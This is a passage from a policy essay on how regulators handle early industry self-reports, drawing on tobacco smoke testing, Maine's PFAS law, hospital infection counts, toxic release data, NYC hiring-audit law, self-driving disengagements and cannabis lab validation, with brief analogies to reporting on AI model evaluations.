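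Laboratories measure smoke with a machine that puffs on a cigarette and collects what comes out. The gentler of the two usual regimens, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls for a 35-millilitre puff once a minute. The intense regimen, from Health Canada, calls for a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds, or 110 millilitres a minute, with the filter's ventilation holes blocked. Real smokers vary in how they puff, and the older US tar and nicotine test used a single gentle regimen.

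The draft guidance recommended both regimens, so that the FDA could see a range of possible deliveries for each product. Every report had to identify the regimen used. The FDA also asked for averages with a measure of spread, and recommended seven repeated measurements for most chemicals and 20 for nicotine and carbon monoxide.

Asking for results under both regimens is a sensible way to act before experts agree on test conditions. The FDA didn't have to decide which regimen was closer to how people smoke, and anyone could compare two brands under either one. But this approach requires more testing. FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2025) estimates about 24 hours of smoke testing for each cigarette report under each regimen. With 243 such reports a year, the second regimen adds more than 5,700 hours, which is more than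 the Commerce Department's estimate for its whole AI reporting rule.

AI developers could similarly report a model's success rate both on single attempts and in sets of ten. A regulator could ask for both figures without first deciding which one matters.

### A temporary list after fourteen years

In the 2012 draft, the FDA said that it intended to move from the short list towards enforcing the full list, and that it expected to revise or withdraw the guidance as it did so. A trade report from that March, CStore Decisions' *FDA Introduces Draft Guidance on MRTPs and HPHCs* (2012), describes the agency as focusing enforcement on the 20 chemicals "during 2012".

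FDA still lists the guidance, dated April 3, 2012, as "Draft" in its *Guidance Related to Tobacco Products*, which has entries as recent as May 2026. The document's pages carry the words "Not for Implementation", although companies have been following its instructions since 2012.

The FDA has not issued the testing regulation either. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* reported in 2021 that the agency had not done so. No such rule appears in FDA's *Rules and Regulations Related to Tobacco Products*, which runs to the end of June 2026. FDA's *Center for Tobacco Products' Regulation and Guidance Policy Agenda*, an undated list of planned work, includes neither the testing regulation nor a final version of the reporting guidance. In January 2025 the agency published final guidance on validating and verifying tobacco test methods, which should improve the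 numbers but is not the regulation Congress ordered.

On April 22, 2026, FDA (2026) announced 18 additions to the long list, bringing the total to 111. The agency had proposed 19 in 2019 and dropped one for lack of evidence. It did not change the short list, so the share of listed chemicals that companies had to report in practice fell from about 22% to 18%.

Several of the additions are chemicals found in e-cigarette liquids. The FDA gained authority over e-cigarettes in 2016, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it did not intend to enforce this reporting duty for them until after it published the final guidance. The unfinished draft, which was written to reduce the burden on cigarette companies, therefore postponed the whole duty for e-cigarette companies. In September 2025 the FDA was still developing the forms for these newer products.

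The long list does have a use when a company applies to market a new product, because the FDA can then get figures for chemicals beyond the short list. In its 2012 draft, the FDA excluded these applications from its leniency and warned that they might need figures for more chemicals. In its 2026 announcement, it also described the updated list as a guide to what it would look at when reviewing them.

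The public has gained less from the arrangement. The law requires the FDA to publish the quantities by brand, in a form that ordinary people will understand and not be misled by. In 2012 the agency planned to do so by April 2013. Lawrence Deyton, who ran its tobacco centre, complained that consumers did not know what was in tobacco products and said that "with this action today FDA is ending that era". In 2026 FDA's *Harmful and Potentially Harmful Constituents (HPHCs)* said that the agency was still researching how to present the figures, and offered three educational videos in the meantime.

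Berman, Byron and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Tobacco Product Information to the Public*, warn that figures meant to inform consumers could also mislead them. A smoker who sees a lower benzene figure beside one brand may well conclude that the brand is safer. A partial list makes that mistake easier, because the brand could be higher in any chemical that nobody had to report.

The short list has become permanent in practice, at least for the products it covers, but the guidance isn't legally binding on the FDA or anyone else, and the agency could start enforcing the full list. That is uncomfortable for companies too, since their exemption depends on a draft. The original reasons for the short list don't explain why it has lasted fourteen years. The rush of 2012 ended long ago, and laboratories had time to expand if anyone was going to pay them for the other tests. But companies had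 no reason to order those tests, so laboratories had little reason to offer them. The short list may therefore have helped prolong the shortage of laboratory capacity that was used to justify it.

The lack of an end date probably mattered most. The FDA's leniency would continue until someone finished either a guidance document or a regulation. Inaction had stalled the EPA's endocrine programme in much the same way.

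Congress had written a better remedy for a shortage of laboratories into section 915. A small manufacturer could get extensions of up to a year each if it showed, at least 90 days before the deadline, that its products were already waiting at a laboratory and that no laboratory could finish them in time at normal prices. Small manufacturers could also test a quarter of their products each year for four years, starting with the best sellers, and buy laboratory services jointly. These provisions reward a company for getting in the queue. None of them has taken effect, because they depend on the regulation that the FDA has not issued.

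### Extending the deadline and accepting a substitute

Maine's 2021 PFAS law was more ambitious than either federal scheme. From January 1, 2023, manufacturers had to notify the state's Department of Environmental Protection of any product sold in Maine that contained intentionally added PFAS. They had to report what the PFAS was for and the amount of each one, either as an exact quantity found with commercially available analytical methods or as a range approved by the department.

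To measure a PFAS precisely, a laboratory normally needs a pure sample of it for comparison, but such samples exist for only a small fraction of the thousands of PFAS. A clothing company might therefore know that a jacket had a fluorinated coating and still be unable to buy a test that would identify every chemical in it. L.L. Bean had described this problem.

Companies also lacked instructions. The department had to write a rule to fill in the details, but it formally proposed one only in February 2023, after the duty had begun, and never finished it for the general reporting duty. Companies had to report under a law whose definitions and reporting ranges could still change.

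The department responded by granting extensions in bulk. Published counts range from about 1,900 to about 2,700. The simplest explanation is that the counts were made at different times, while more requests were coming in. Some may also have counted requests and others companies, which would matter if a trade association asked on behalf of its members. By any of these counts, an extension was a normal way to deal with the law.

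Offering extensions encourages companies to request them rather than comply early. A request took only a letter, while early compliance meant paying for tests that the final rule might not accept and disclosing ingredients before competitors did. The FDA was lenient too, but it still got 20 figures from each cigarette maker. Maine's extensions only moved the date, so the state learned nothing about the products in the meantime. It could have asked for something in return, such as a list of the products a company knew to contain PFAS, which requires no lab tests.

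In June 2023 the legislature amended the law to move the deadline to January 1, 2025, and exempt manufacturers with 25 or fewer employees. The amendment also let companies report total organic fluorine if they did not know the amount of each PFAS, and base their figures on information from a supplier.

Total organic fluorine is a measure of all the fluorine in carbon-based chemicals. A laboratory typically burns a sample, captures the fluorine released and subtracts the part that came from inorganic sources such as fluoride salts. This detects PFAS that the laboratory could not have identified individually, but it cannot show which PFAS are present. For example, 69 milligrams of organic fluorine could come from about 100 milligrams of PFOA, a toxic PFAS that many countries have restricted, or from about 91 milligrams of PTFE, the polymer on non-stick pans. The law covered only PFAS that the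 manufacturer added on purpose, which the test cannot distinguish from contamination.

So total organic fluorine is a good substitute for the state to use when estimating roughly how much PFAS is coming in, but a poor one for identifying dangerous products. It also changes what companies try to improve, because a manufacturer can reduce its total by using less of a coating but gets no credit for replacing a harmful PFAS with a less harmful one that contains as much fluorine. Written biology exams are a similar substitute in AI evaluations, and are much easier to run than a test of whether a model can help someone through laboratory work. A high score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish which kind of help the model can give.

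Relying on supplier information makes sense because the law covered deliberately added PFAS, so the company that mixed the coating could know without testing whether it had added any. But a retailer may be several companies removed from whoever made the coating, and a supplier may regard the formula as a trade secret. Under this wording, firms benefit from asking their suppliers, which costs little, but a retailer has little reason to doubt a convenient answer unless someone tests a few products in a laboratory.

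Nobody found out how well the substitutes would work across the whole market, because in April 2024, more than eight months before the new deadline, the legislature rewrote the law and repealed the general reporting duty. The revised law relies mainly on sales bans, which take effect in stages for different kinds of products. Reporting is still required only for products that the state exempts from a ban because it considers their use of PFAS "currently unavoidable". Companies that had waited never had to meet the general duty, while those that had paid for early tests had prepared for a requirement that no longer existed. Some of that work may have been useful under other states' laws, but a company could reasonably take Maine's repeal into account when deciding whether to comply early with the next such law.

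### Combining the approaches

A drafter can combine these wordings. An AI law could require a short list of tests that developers already know how to run and ask for the results of any other tests in the same areas. It could also make each company state where it had done no testing. The short list would prevent a company from filing an empty report, and the wider request would bring in results on dangers the list missed.

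Relief from the duty needs as much care as the duty itself. A company should get an extension if it can show what it is waiting for, and it should file what it already knows in the meantime. A short list should expire on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons. Expiry could suddenly require companies to report results that no laboratory can produce, but that risk would give the regulator and the industry a reason to finish the protocol.

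| Duty | What firms owed in the interim | Cheapest way to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Results of any red-teaming they had run in four areas | Run fewer or weaker tests where a bad result is likely | Commerce ran a confidential survey; President Trump revoked the order before Commerce finalised its rule |
| US tobacco law, from 2012 | Amounts of 20 chemicals, in place of the full list of 93 | Measure those 20 and nothing else | The short list remains in a draft, while the full list has grown to 111 |
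| Maine PFAS law, extensions in 2023 | Nothing until a later date | Ask for more time | The state granted about 1,900 to 2,700 extensions, depending on the count |
| Maine PFAS law, as amended in 2023 | Amounts of each PFAS, or total organic fluorine if those were unknown; supplier information allowed | Report a total, or pass on a supplier's answer | The legislature repealed the general duty before the new deadline |

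## Reading the first reports

A figure in a first report can change for reasons unrelated to what it should measure. A hospital that reports few infections may be very clean, or its staff may not be looking for them. US experience with hospital infections, toxic chemicals, hiring software and self-driving cars shows that this happens easily and that simple checks can often expose it.

### Undercounting in Pennsylvania's hospitals

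In January 2004, Pennsylvania hospitals had to start reporting infections that patients caught during their stay. The reports went to the Pennsylvania Health Care Cost Containment Council (PHC4), a state agency that publishes data on the cost and quality of care. At first, hospitals had to report only infections from urinary catheters, ventilators and central lines (tubes into a large vein), and those that followed orthopaedic, neurological or circulatory surgery. PHC4 used the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) definition of a hospital infection, which is one that was neither present nor developing when the patient arrived. But each hospital could choose how to look for cases.

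PHC4's *Hospital-acquired Infections in Pennsylvania* (2005) put the total for 2004 at 11,668 infected patients, or 7.5 per 1,000 admissions. The agency also searched the hospitals' bills for diagnosis codes that might indicate a hospital infection and found them for 115,631 patients, almost ten times as many.

Much of that gap came from the bills, because a billing code shows that a patient had pneumonia but not when it began or whether a ventilator caused it. The bills contained about 24 times as many pneumonia cases as the hospitals had reported, but only about three times as many surgical infections. This difference makes sense because people often arrive at hospital with pneumonia, while surgical infections usually do come from a hospital. Carolyn Scanlan, who ran the state's hospital association, objected that the bills included infections patients already had on admission. PHC4's director,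 Marc Volavka, replied that an infectious disease specialist had helped remove such cases, according to KFF Health News' *Pennsylvania Becomes First State to Publicly Report Number of Patients*.

*First Year of Mandatory Reporting of Healthcare-Associated Infections, Pennsylvania* (Julian, Brumbach and colleagues, 2006) describes how staff at one Pennsylvania hospital, the Milton S. Hershey Medical Center, checked their own records against the formal case definitions. Billing codes had flagged 525 possible urinary, surgical and ventilator infections in the last quarter of 2004. Only 15% or 16% of each type met the definitions.

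If that share held across the state, about 17,000 of the billed cases would be real, roughly 50% more than the hospitals reported. This estimate is rough because it applies three months of data from one hospital to all the others. Bills also miss real infections. *The value of administrative data for the surveillance of healthcare-associated infections*, a review of 57 studies, found that billing and similar records caught 18% to 63% of true cases, depending on the type of infection. So the true figure for 2004 was probably well above 11,668 and far below 115,631.

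The distribution of reports among hospitals was stronger evidence of undercounting. In the last quarter of 2004, 16 of the 173 hospitals reported no infections, and several of the 16 were large. (Some news reports gave the impression that they reported none all year.) At the statewide rate, a hospital that admits 2,000 patients a year would have fewer than four infections a quarter, and probably fewer still if it does little surgery, so a zero is believable. A hospital with 25,000 admissions would have almost 50, so a zero almost certainly means that it did not look for infections or did not report them.

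At the other extreme, 29 hospitals with a quarter of the admissions reported more than half of the infections, according to MDedge's *Pa. Pushes for Hospital Disclosure on Infections*. Some of them may have had sicker patients, but many were probably just more diligent. Volavka said PHC4 had given many hospitals "lenient time frames and extensions", and threatened to publish results by hospital unless reporting improved.

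### Why the infection rate rose by more than half

In 2005 Pennsylvania's hospitals reported 19,154 infected patients, or 12.2 per 1,000. Anyone who saw only this rate and the one for 2004 would think that the risk of infection had risen 60% in a year.

Hospitals might have reported more infections because the law required more reporting, because they got better at finding and reporting infections, or because more patients caught them. The dates help separate these explanations. From July 2005 hospitals had to report infections after all types of surgery, and from October they had to include pneumonia, bloodstream infections and urinary infections that did not involve a device. A PHC4 research brief from March 2006 gives a rate of 11.5 for the first nine months of 2005, so most of the rise came before the October change.

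The July change can't explain much of the increase either. The number of patients whose only infection was surgical rose by about 300 over the whole year, out of a total increase of about 7,500. There is no sign that infections in the original surgical categories fell at the same time, which could have hidden a larger effect from wider reporting. More than two-thirds of the total increase came from urinary infections.

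The remaining explanations are better reporting and a real rise in infections. The death rate among infected patients fell from 15.4% to 12.9%, which fits better reporting, because a hospital that looks harder will mostly find milder cases it used to miss. PHC4's *Hospital-acquired Infections in Pennsylvania* (2006) gives more direct evidence. Three hospitals used software that searched laboratory and clinical records for infections, though one used it only in the last quarter. Together they reported 31.4 infected patients per 1,000, more than twice the state average, but only 6.4% of those patients died. Their higher infection rate was probably due to better detection rather than worse hygiene.

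So better reporting probably explains most of the rise in 2005, and wider requirements probably explain most of the rest. There may also have been a small real increase, but the figures are consistent with no real increase at all.

PHC4 advised readers to follow each hospital over time and warned them not to compare hospitals with each other, but it printed the results in groups of similar hospitals. Patrick Brennan, who directed infection control at the University of Pennsylvania, said in Relias Media's *Were ICPs heard?* that this "sort of begs that comparison". Brennan was right, because a warning does little to stop readers from comparing hospitals when a table lists their names and rates.

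The agency handled the following year better. In 2006, the first year in which hospitals had to report every type of infection, the headline rate rose again, by 57% to 19.2. PHC4's 2008 edition therefore included a separate comparison of the last quarters of 2005 and 2006, when the requirements were most alike. On that basis the rate fell by 7%, from 16.3 to 15.1.

The 2009 edition was the first to compare two full years using the same categories, and it reported a fall from 19.2 in 2006 to 17.7 in 2007. This was probably a real improvement, because PHC4's audits had found that reporting was becoming more accurate, and more complete reporting would have pushed the rate up.

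### Moving to the national system

Act 52, a 2007 state law, required Pennsylvania hospitals to report through the CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network from February 14, 2008, about four years after reporting began. The state had used the CDC's basic definition from the start, but the national system came with a manual of detailed instructions, which hospitals now had to apply continuously to all patients in the building.

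Adopting the common method did not immediately produce good data. Stephen Ostroff, who directed the state health department's Bureau of Epidemiology, described the early data as "variable" in quality and considered them stable enough to use only from the middle of 2008. In his slides, he called the first report a pilot and made 2009 the baseline for measuring progress. The pilot covered the second half of 2008 and recorded 13,771 infections, or 2.84 per 1,000 days of hospitalisation, according to Infection Control Today's *HAIs Topped 13,000 in Second Half of 2008*.

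The old rates were per 1,000 patients and the new ones were per 1,000 days, so they could not be compared directly. Converting the new rates to the old unit does not make them comparable either. PHC4's *The Impact of Healthcare-associated Infections in Pennsylvania* (2011) found that 1.2% of patients caught an infection in 2009. That is 12 per 1,000, a third below the 2007 rate, but the 2009 figure also covers psychiatric, rehabilitation and other specialist hospitals, and hospitals had identified the infections under the new instructions. The Pennsylvania Department of Health estimated a much smaller improvement of 12.5% between 2008 and 2009. It had to estimate because the state had full-year data only for 2009, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Report Finds Drop in Pennsylvania Hospital Infections* explains. The department reported a further fall of 3.4% in 2010.

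The state began comparing hospitals more fairly. It calculated how many infections each hospital would have at the statewide rate, then divided the actual number by that. In one of Ostroff's examples, the state rate is 4.8 catheter infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. A hospital with 23,500 such days would have about 113 infections at that rate, so if it reports 200, its ratio is 1.77. The state's full calculation also adjusted for the type of ward and how heavily each hospital used the devices.

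But a hospital could still get a good ratio by missing infections. The department planned to check hospitals' reports and search for unreported cases, starting with hospitals that had low rates or unusual patterns. It had hoped to do this in time for its 2009 report, but the work started late.

### Toxic releases that fell on paper

The Toxics Release Inventory raised the opposite suspicion, because reported releases fell. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Manufacturers above certain size thresholds had to tell EPA each year how much of each listed chemical every plant released into the air, water or land.

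Plants could use existing data or, if they had none, reasonable estimates instead of taking new measurements. AMSA, an association of sewerage agencies, complained that similar plants could report very different amounts because they estimated differently.

A change in the estimation method could also lower a factory's reported releases. Suppose a paint factory uses a million pounds of solvent a year and its engineers assume that 5% evaporates, so they report a release of 50,000 pounds. The next year they use a newer formula that puts evaporation at 2%, and they report 20,000 pounds. The reported release has fallen by 60%, even though the same amount of solvent evaporated in both years.

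*Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) finds that reported releases fell by 37% between 1988 and 1993, and by 46% by 1999. These figures leave out 1987, the first year of reporting. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) notes that the data for that year is widely regarded as unreliable. Firms kept revising their figures, and some reported a total smaller than the sum of its parts. Quality checks began only with the 1996 reporting year, and covered only about 50 plants at a time.

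Researchers soon asked how much of the decline was real. Poje and Horowitz warned in 1990 that changes in analytical methods could move the totals from year to year. For *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998), Natan and Miller surveyed plants by telephone, mainly those that had reported large changes. According to the summary in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008), changes in operations and production levels explained more than 90% of the reductions.

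That is fairly reassuring, since it leaves less than 10% for new estimation methods and other changes made only on paper. But a plant that makes less paint will release less solvent without becoming any cleaner, and the 90% includes such cases. The survey also relied on companies to explain their own numbers.

Air monitors offered a more independent check. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with concentrations at EPA's monitoring stations and found that large reported drops did not always match similar drops in the air. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants that don't have to report, so a single mismatch proves little about a particular factory, though a pattern of mismatches is harder to dismiss.

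They also looked at the first digits of the numbers. In many datasets that span a wide range, about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. People who guess or invent figures tend not to reproduce it. The monitors' readings for lead and nitric acid had the expected kind of pattern, but the companies' reports did not, which suggested that plants were not estimating these two heavily regulated chemicals accurately. The test is inexpensive and needs only the reports, but it can't identify which plants misreported or distinguish dishonesty from careless rounding. Researchers have looked for suspicious patterns in the results of cannabis laboratories in a similar way.

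Other studies had mixed findings. Currie and Schmieder describe one that found systematic underreporting in the aluminium industry. Another followed a campaign in Minnesota to find companies that had not reported at all, and concluded that these were mostly small polluters whose absence had little effect on the totals. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that reports on lead became more accurate after EPA tightened its rules in 2001.

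Mistakes can also make a plant look worse than it is. Polluters' own reports appeared to show a hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, but a reporter ProPublica sent to investigate found that "none of it was true".

Even when pollution really falls, the reporting duty may have little to do with it. Bui studied petroleum refineries, which became substantially cleaner, and found strong evidence that much of the improvement was a by-product of ordinary regulation of other air pollutants. Equipment that a refinery installs to meet those rules can also remove toxic chemicals. Public reporting may have helped, especially where state governments used the data to set their own targets, but a regulator should not credit reporting with the whole decline.

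### Silence under New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 produced very few reports to check. The law, which the City Council passed in November 2021, bars employers from using software to score or screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested the software for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results online.

The law took effect on January 1, 2023, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did not adopt its final rules until April. It began enforcing the law on July 5.

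The central calculation is simple. An auditor works out the selection rate for each group by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and then divides it by the highest rate:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 90 of 300 men (30%) and 40 of 200 women (20%). The impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the ratio from the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, although US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

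The final rules settled most of the arithmetic but were much less clear about who had to do it. A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters read each CV alongside the score can decide, without telling anyone, that the law does not apply.

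In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports, posted by fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices telling applicants about automated hiring tools.

The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have used it only for jobs outside the city. Others may have had tools that fell outside the narrow definition, or posted their audits where the students did not find them. The phrase "null compliance" refers to the problem that a visitor to an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has nothing to report or is ignoring the law.

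An employer with a ratio of 0.6 also has a strong motive to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, because publishing the figure could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The maximum fine for a first violation is $500, far less than the cost of a lawsuit.

A later audit by the New York State Comptroller suggests that at least some of the employers that did not report should have. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they do not know an employer is using. When the auditors tested the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right department.

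The auditors found only potential violations, and 32 companies are a small sample. But 17 is far more than one, and both counts cover the same companies. To find out why the remaining employers have posted no audit, an official would have to ask them which tools they use or get customer lists from the firms that sell the tools. A law could make this easier by requiring any employer that uses hiring software to post either an audit or a short statement of why it does not need one.

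### Counting disengagements

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars to file an annual list of "disengagements". The rules defined these as occasions when the self-driving mode switched off because the technology had failed, or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately, but each company decided for itself what to count.

The second part of the definition depends on judgement. If a car slows down behind a parked lorry and the driver takes over to go round it, one company might record a disengagement because the car seemed stuck. Another might decide that the car was in no danger and leave the event out.

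Google's first report, which covered September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. Its drivers had taken control many thousands of times, but Google considered most of these routine. It used simulations to work out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. This method was thoughtful and probably better than counting every intervention, but it let Google decide which of its own interventions mattered.

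Apple's reports show how much the counting method could matter. Until mid-2018, Apple counted disengagements broadly and reported roughly one per mile. It then switched to counting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation, and its reported rate fell to about one every 2,000 miles. The cars may also have improved, but they are very unlikely to have become 2,000 times better in a few months.

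News outlets nevertheless divided each company's miles by its disengagements and published the results as a ranking. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first, with six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, drove about 1.45 million miles and had one disengagement about every 13,000 miles. A year earlier, Baidu's figure had been about one every 200 miles.

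That jump alone should have made readers cautious. The ranking was also statistically weak, because Baidu had only six events and chance could easily account for the difference. A standard 95% range for Baidu's rate runs from about one event every 8,000 miles to one every 49,000, which includes Waymo's figure. The calculation also assumes that both companies counted the same things and drove on similar roads, and an empty suburban road at noon is much easier than central San Francisco in the evening rush.

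Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, attacked the measure in a January 2020 essay called *The Disengagement Myth*. Vogt had a stake in this, since Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco and thought the figures gave it too little credit for doing so, but his criticism was sound. A public ranking can also make testing more dangerous, because a company that wants a better number may encourage its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over.

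The DMV eventually took a similar view. In April 2025 it proposed rules that would replace the disengagement count with reports on system failures that affect the car's ability to drive, and would add data on events such as hard braking and cars that become stuck in the road. Hard braking is easier to compare because a regulator can define it as a particular rate of deceleration, which a sensor can record without anyone judging whether the event was important. The new reports still need a clear definition of a system failure, or companies will again have to decide for themselves what counts.

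### Three checks for a first batch of reports

A regulator or journalist can run the following checks without settling the test method first. The checks also work on AI model reports, although less outside data is available for them.

1. **Count the zeros and the missing reports.** Work out how many events each firm would have if it matched the average, as with the Pennsylvania hospital that should have had almost 50 infections. Contact the firms with the largest gap between the expected and reported numbers first. A small firm's zero may be perfectly genuine, and a missing report may mean that the duty does not apply, so ask before accusing anyone.

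2. **Compare the reports with something the firms did not prepare for the purpose.** Bills, air monitors and crash records are all useful. The outside source will have its own errors, so take a sample of the cases where the two disagree and examine them by hand. Without the work at Hershey, it would have been easy to believe that Pennsylvania's hospitals had hidden 100,000 infections.

3. **Mark every change of method on the chart.** This includes changes in who must report, what counts, how firms estimate it and what the total is divided by. If a figure jumps at one of those points, assume that the method caused it until there is evidence of something else. The best remedy is to have firms report one period under both the old and new methods. If it is too late for that, compare the two periods with the most similar rules, as PHC4 did.

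### What the first reports were good for

First reports were most useful for comparing a hospital, plant or place with itself over time. A hospital that kept its staff, software and definitions the same could learn something from a rise in its own infections, even if comparing its rate with a neighbour's revealed little. Brennan thought the Pennsylvania figures could at least start useful conversations between patients and doctors about the reasons for a hospital's number.

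Currie and Schmieder used the toxic release data in this way. They looked only at chemicals and industries whose reporting requirements stayed the same from 1988 to 1999, and found that babies in a county did worse when its plants reported larger releases. The effects were much larger for chemicals known to harm development. Releases near the ground also did more harm than those from tall stacks, which carry pollution further away. These patterns would be very hard to explain if the reports were pure noise, so data can be good enough to detect a danger across thousands of factories even when they are too poor to rank two of them.

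The first reports also showed which methods of finding infections worked. The high counts at the three Pennsylvania hospitals with electronic surveillance drew attention to how many infections other hospitals might be missing. In 2006, PHC4 and a charitable foundation gave grants to 11 facilities to install similar systems.

At Hershey, however, the earliest review of a case came one or two months after the infection began, too late to help much in stopping an outbreak. Julian and colleagues concluded that, despite a major effort to comply, the data were of little use to the hospital's own infection control staff. They advised other states to standardise an efficient method that would produce data hospitals could act on.

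## Choosing and validating a common method

Once the first reports show that firms are measuring in different ways, someone has to turn their methods into one test protocol. Chemists have an established routine for this. It can make the results of honest laboratories agree much more closely, but regulators of cannabis and mobile phones have found that it leaves other problems unsolved.

### From many methods to one

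A drafting group first collects the methods that laboratories already use. It reads the written procedures, drops those that are too vague to follow or too expensive to run, and keeps one or a few candidates.

*Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies* (Horwitz, 1995) sets out widely used rules for validating a candidate method. The method needs adequate testing within one laboratory before anyone organises a larger study. Its developers should know roughly how much its results scatter, whether they tend to be too high or too low, and whether other substances in the sample interfere.

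The organisers then send identical samples to several laboratories, which all follow the same written instructions. The normal minimum is eight laboratories and five materials. In the preferred design, each laboratory tests two samples of a material once each, and the samples differ only slightly in concentration. Organisers can also send the same material twice under different codes. In both designs, the analyst doesn't know how close the two results should be.

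If a result looks odd, the organisers should ask the laboratory about it, since they may find a simple mistake. They can also use statistical tests to remove outliers, but they must not remove more than two laboratories in nine. Without that cap, organisers could make almost any method look good by discarding the laboratories that disagreed.

The remaining results show how much variation comes from within laboratories and how much from differences between them:

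reproducibility variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Each s is a standard deviation, a measure of typical scatter. Here s_r measures the scatter among repeated tests in one laboratory, s_L measures how much laboratories differ, and s_R combines both to measure the scatter among single results from different laboratories.

In an invented example, several laboratories measure THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, in identical samples of dried flower. The standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points within laboratories and 1.5 between them. The corresponding variances, 0.25 and 2.25, add up to 2.5, so the combined standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points.

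Results from two honest laboratories testing the same material should differ by no more than 2.8 × s_R about 95% of the time. The multiplier is 1.96 × √2, where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations that covers 95% of differences, and √2 accounts for the difference between two results scattering more than a single result. In the example, the limit is about 4.4 percentage points, so one laboratory could report 20% THC and another 24% for the same plant without either doing anything wrong.

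The example also shows that a drafting group should focus on reducing the differences between laboratories. Halving those differences would reduce the combined figure from 1.6 to 0.9, while halving the scatter within laboratories would only reduce it to 1.5.

Because of those differences, a grower can gain from laboratory shopping, which means choosing a laboratory for the result it is likely to give. If a grower sends samples to five laboratories and keeps the highest result, the expected gain is 1.16 times s_R when errors follow a normal distribution, or about 1.8 points here. The laboratory that gave the highest result probably reads high consistently, so if the grower sent every later batch there, the average gain would still be about 1.7 points. An AI developer that hired five evaluators and published only the most reassuring result would benefit in the same way.

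Once the drafting group knows the variation, it can set limits, such as how far a retest may differ from the original before a regulator investigates. In the example, a regulator that investigated every gap above two points would investigate more than a third of pairs of honestly reported results. ASTM, a standards organisation, helps regulators avoid this mistake by requiring all its test methods to include a statement of repeatability and reproducibility.

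The last steps are accreditation and auditing. An accreditation body checks that a laboratory has the staff, equipment and procedures to run the method properly. Auditors later send the laboratory samples with known or agreed values. Horwitz separates these exercises from the earlier validation study because they test the laboratory rather than the method. A laboratory that does badly in the validation study may have received poor instructions, but that explanation is much less likely once the method has been validated.

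### Who writes the method, and whose method wins

Drafting committees usually bring together regulators, testing laboratories, manufacturers and a few academics. Any national standards body interested in a subject has a right to a place on the relevant committee at ISO, the international standards organisation, according to ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025). Consumer groups can sometimes take part, but few can pay a specialist to attend meetings for years.

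Firms' existing methods tend to be chosen partly because data on them already exist. ISO (2023) notes that the laboratory that developed a method has often validated it alone before the joint study begins. A better idea that nobody has tried can't meet the requirement for prior testing, and an outsider may have no laboratory to test it in.

Cost also favours methods that laboratories already use. An early draft of California's cannabis testing method called for a cryogenic grinder, which freezes samples before grinding them and costs $20,000 to $35,000. After public comments, the regulator accepted any grinder that could reduce the sample to pieces smaller than a millimetre. It kept high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which separates the compounds in a sample so that an instrument can measure each one. A suitable HPLC system cost about $60,000, but HPLC was already the most common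 technique in the industry. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2023) puts the yearly cost of the new method at about $23,000 for a laboratory that already had the main equipment.

Starting from existing practice often makes sense, because a common method is of little use if few laboratories can run it. But existing methods can share a weakness, and a committee of people who use them may be slow to notice it.

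### Cannabis potency without a common method

US states that legalised cannabis required potency tests well before they had a standard way to do them. In California, nobody could sell a batch until a licensed laboratory had tested a representative sample and issued a certificate of its contents (California Department of Cannabis Control, 2022). Growers choose and pay the laboratory, and they want a high THC result because customers pay more for stronger cannabis.

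The best evidence on differences between laboratories comes from Washington State. Jikomes and Zoorob (2018), in *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically*, used results that laboratories filed with the state between 2014 and 2017. An outside analyst found duplicates in their dataset. Jikomes and Zoorob (2020), in *Author Correction*, reran the analysis on 215,285 results and reached the same conclusions.

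The six largest laboratories reported median THC levels for ordinary high-THC flower ranging from 17.6% to 23.1%. A random result from the laboratory with the highest median had an 82% chance of exceeding one from the laboratory with the lowest.

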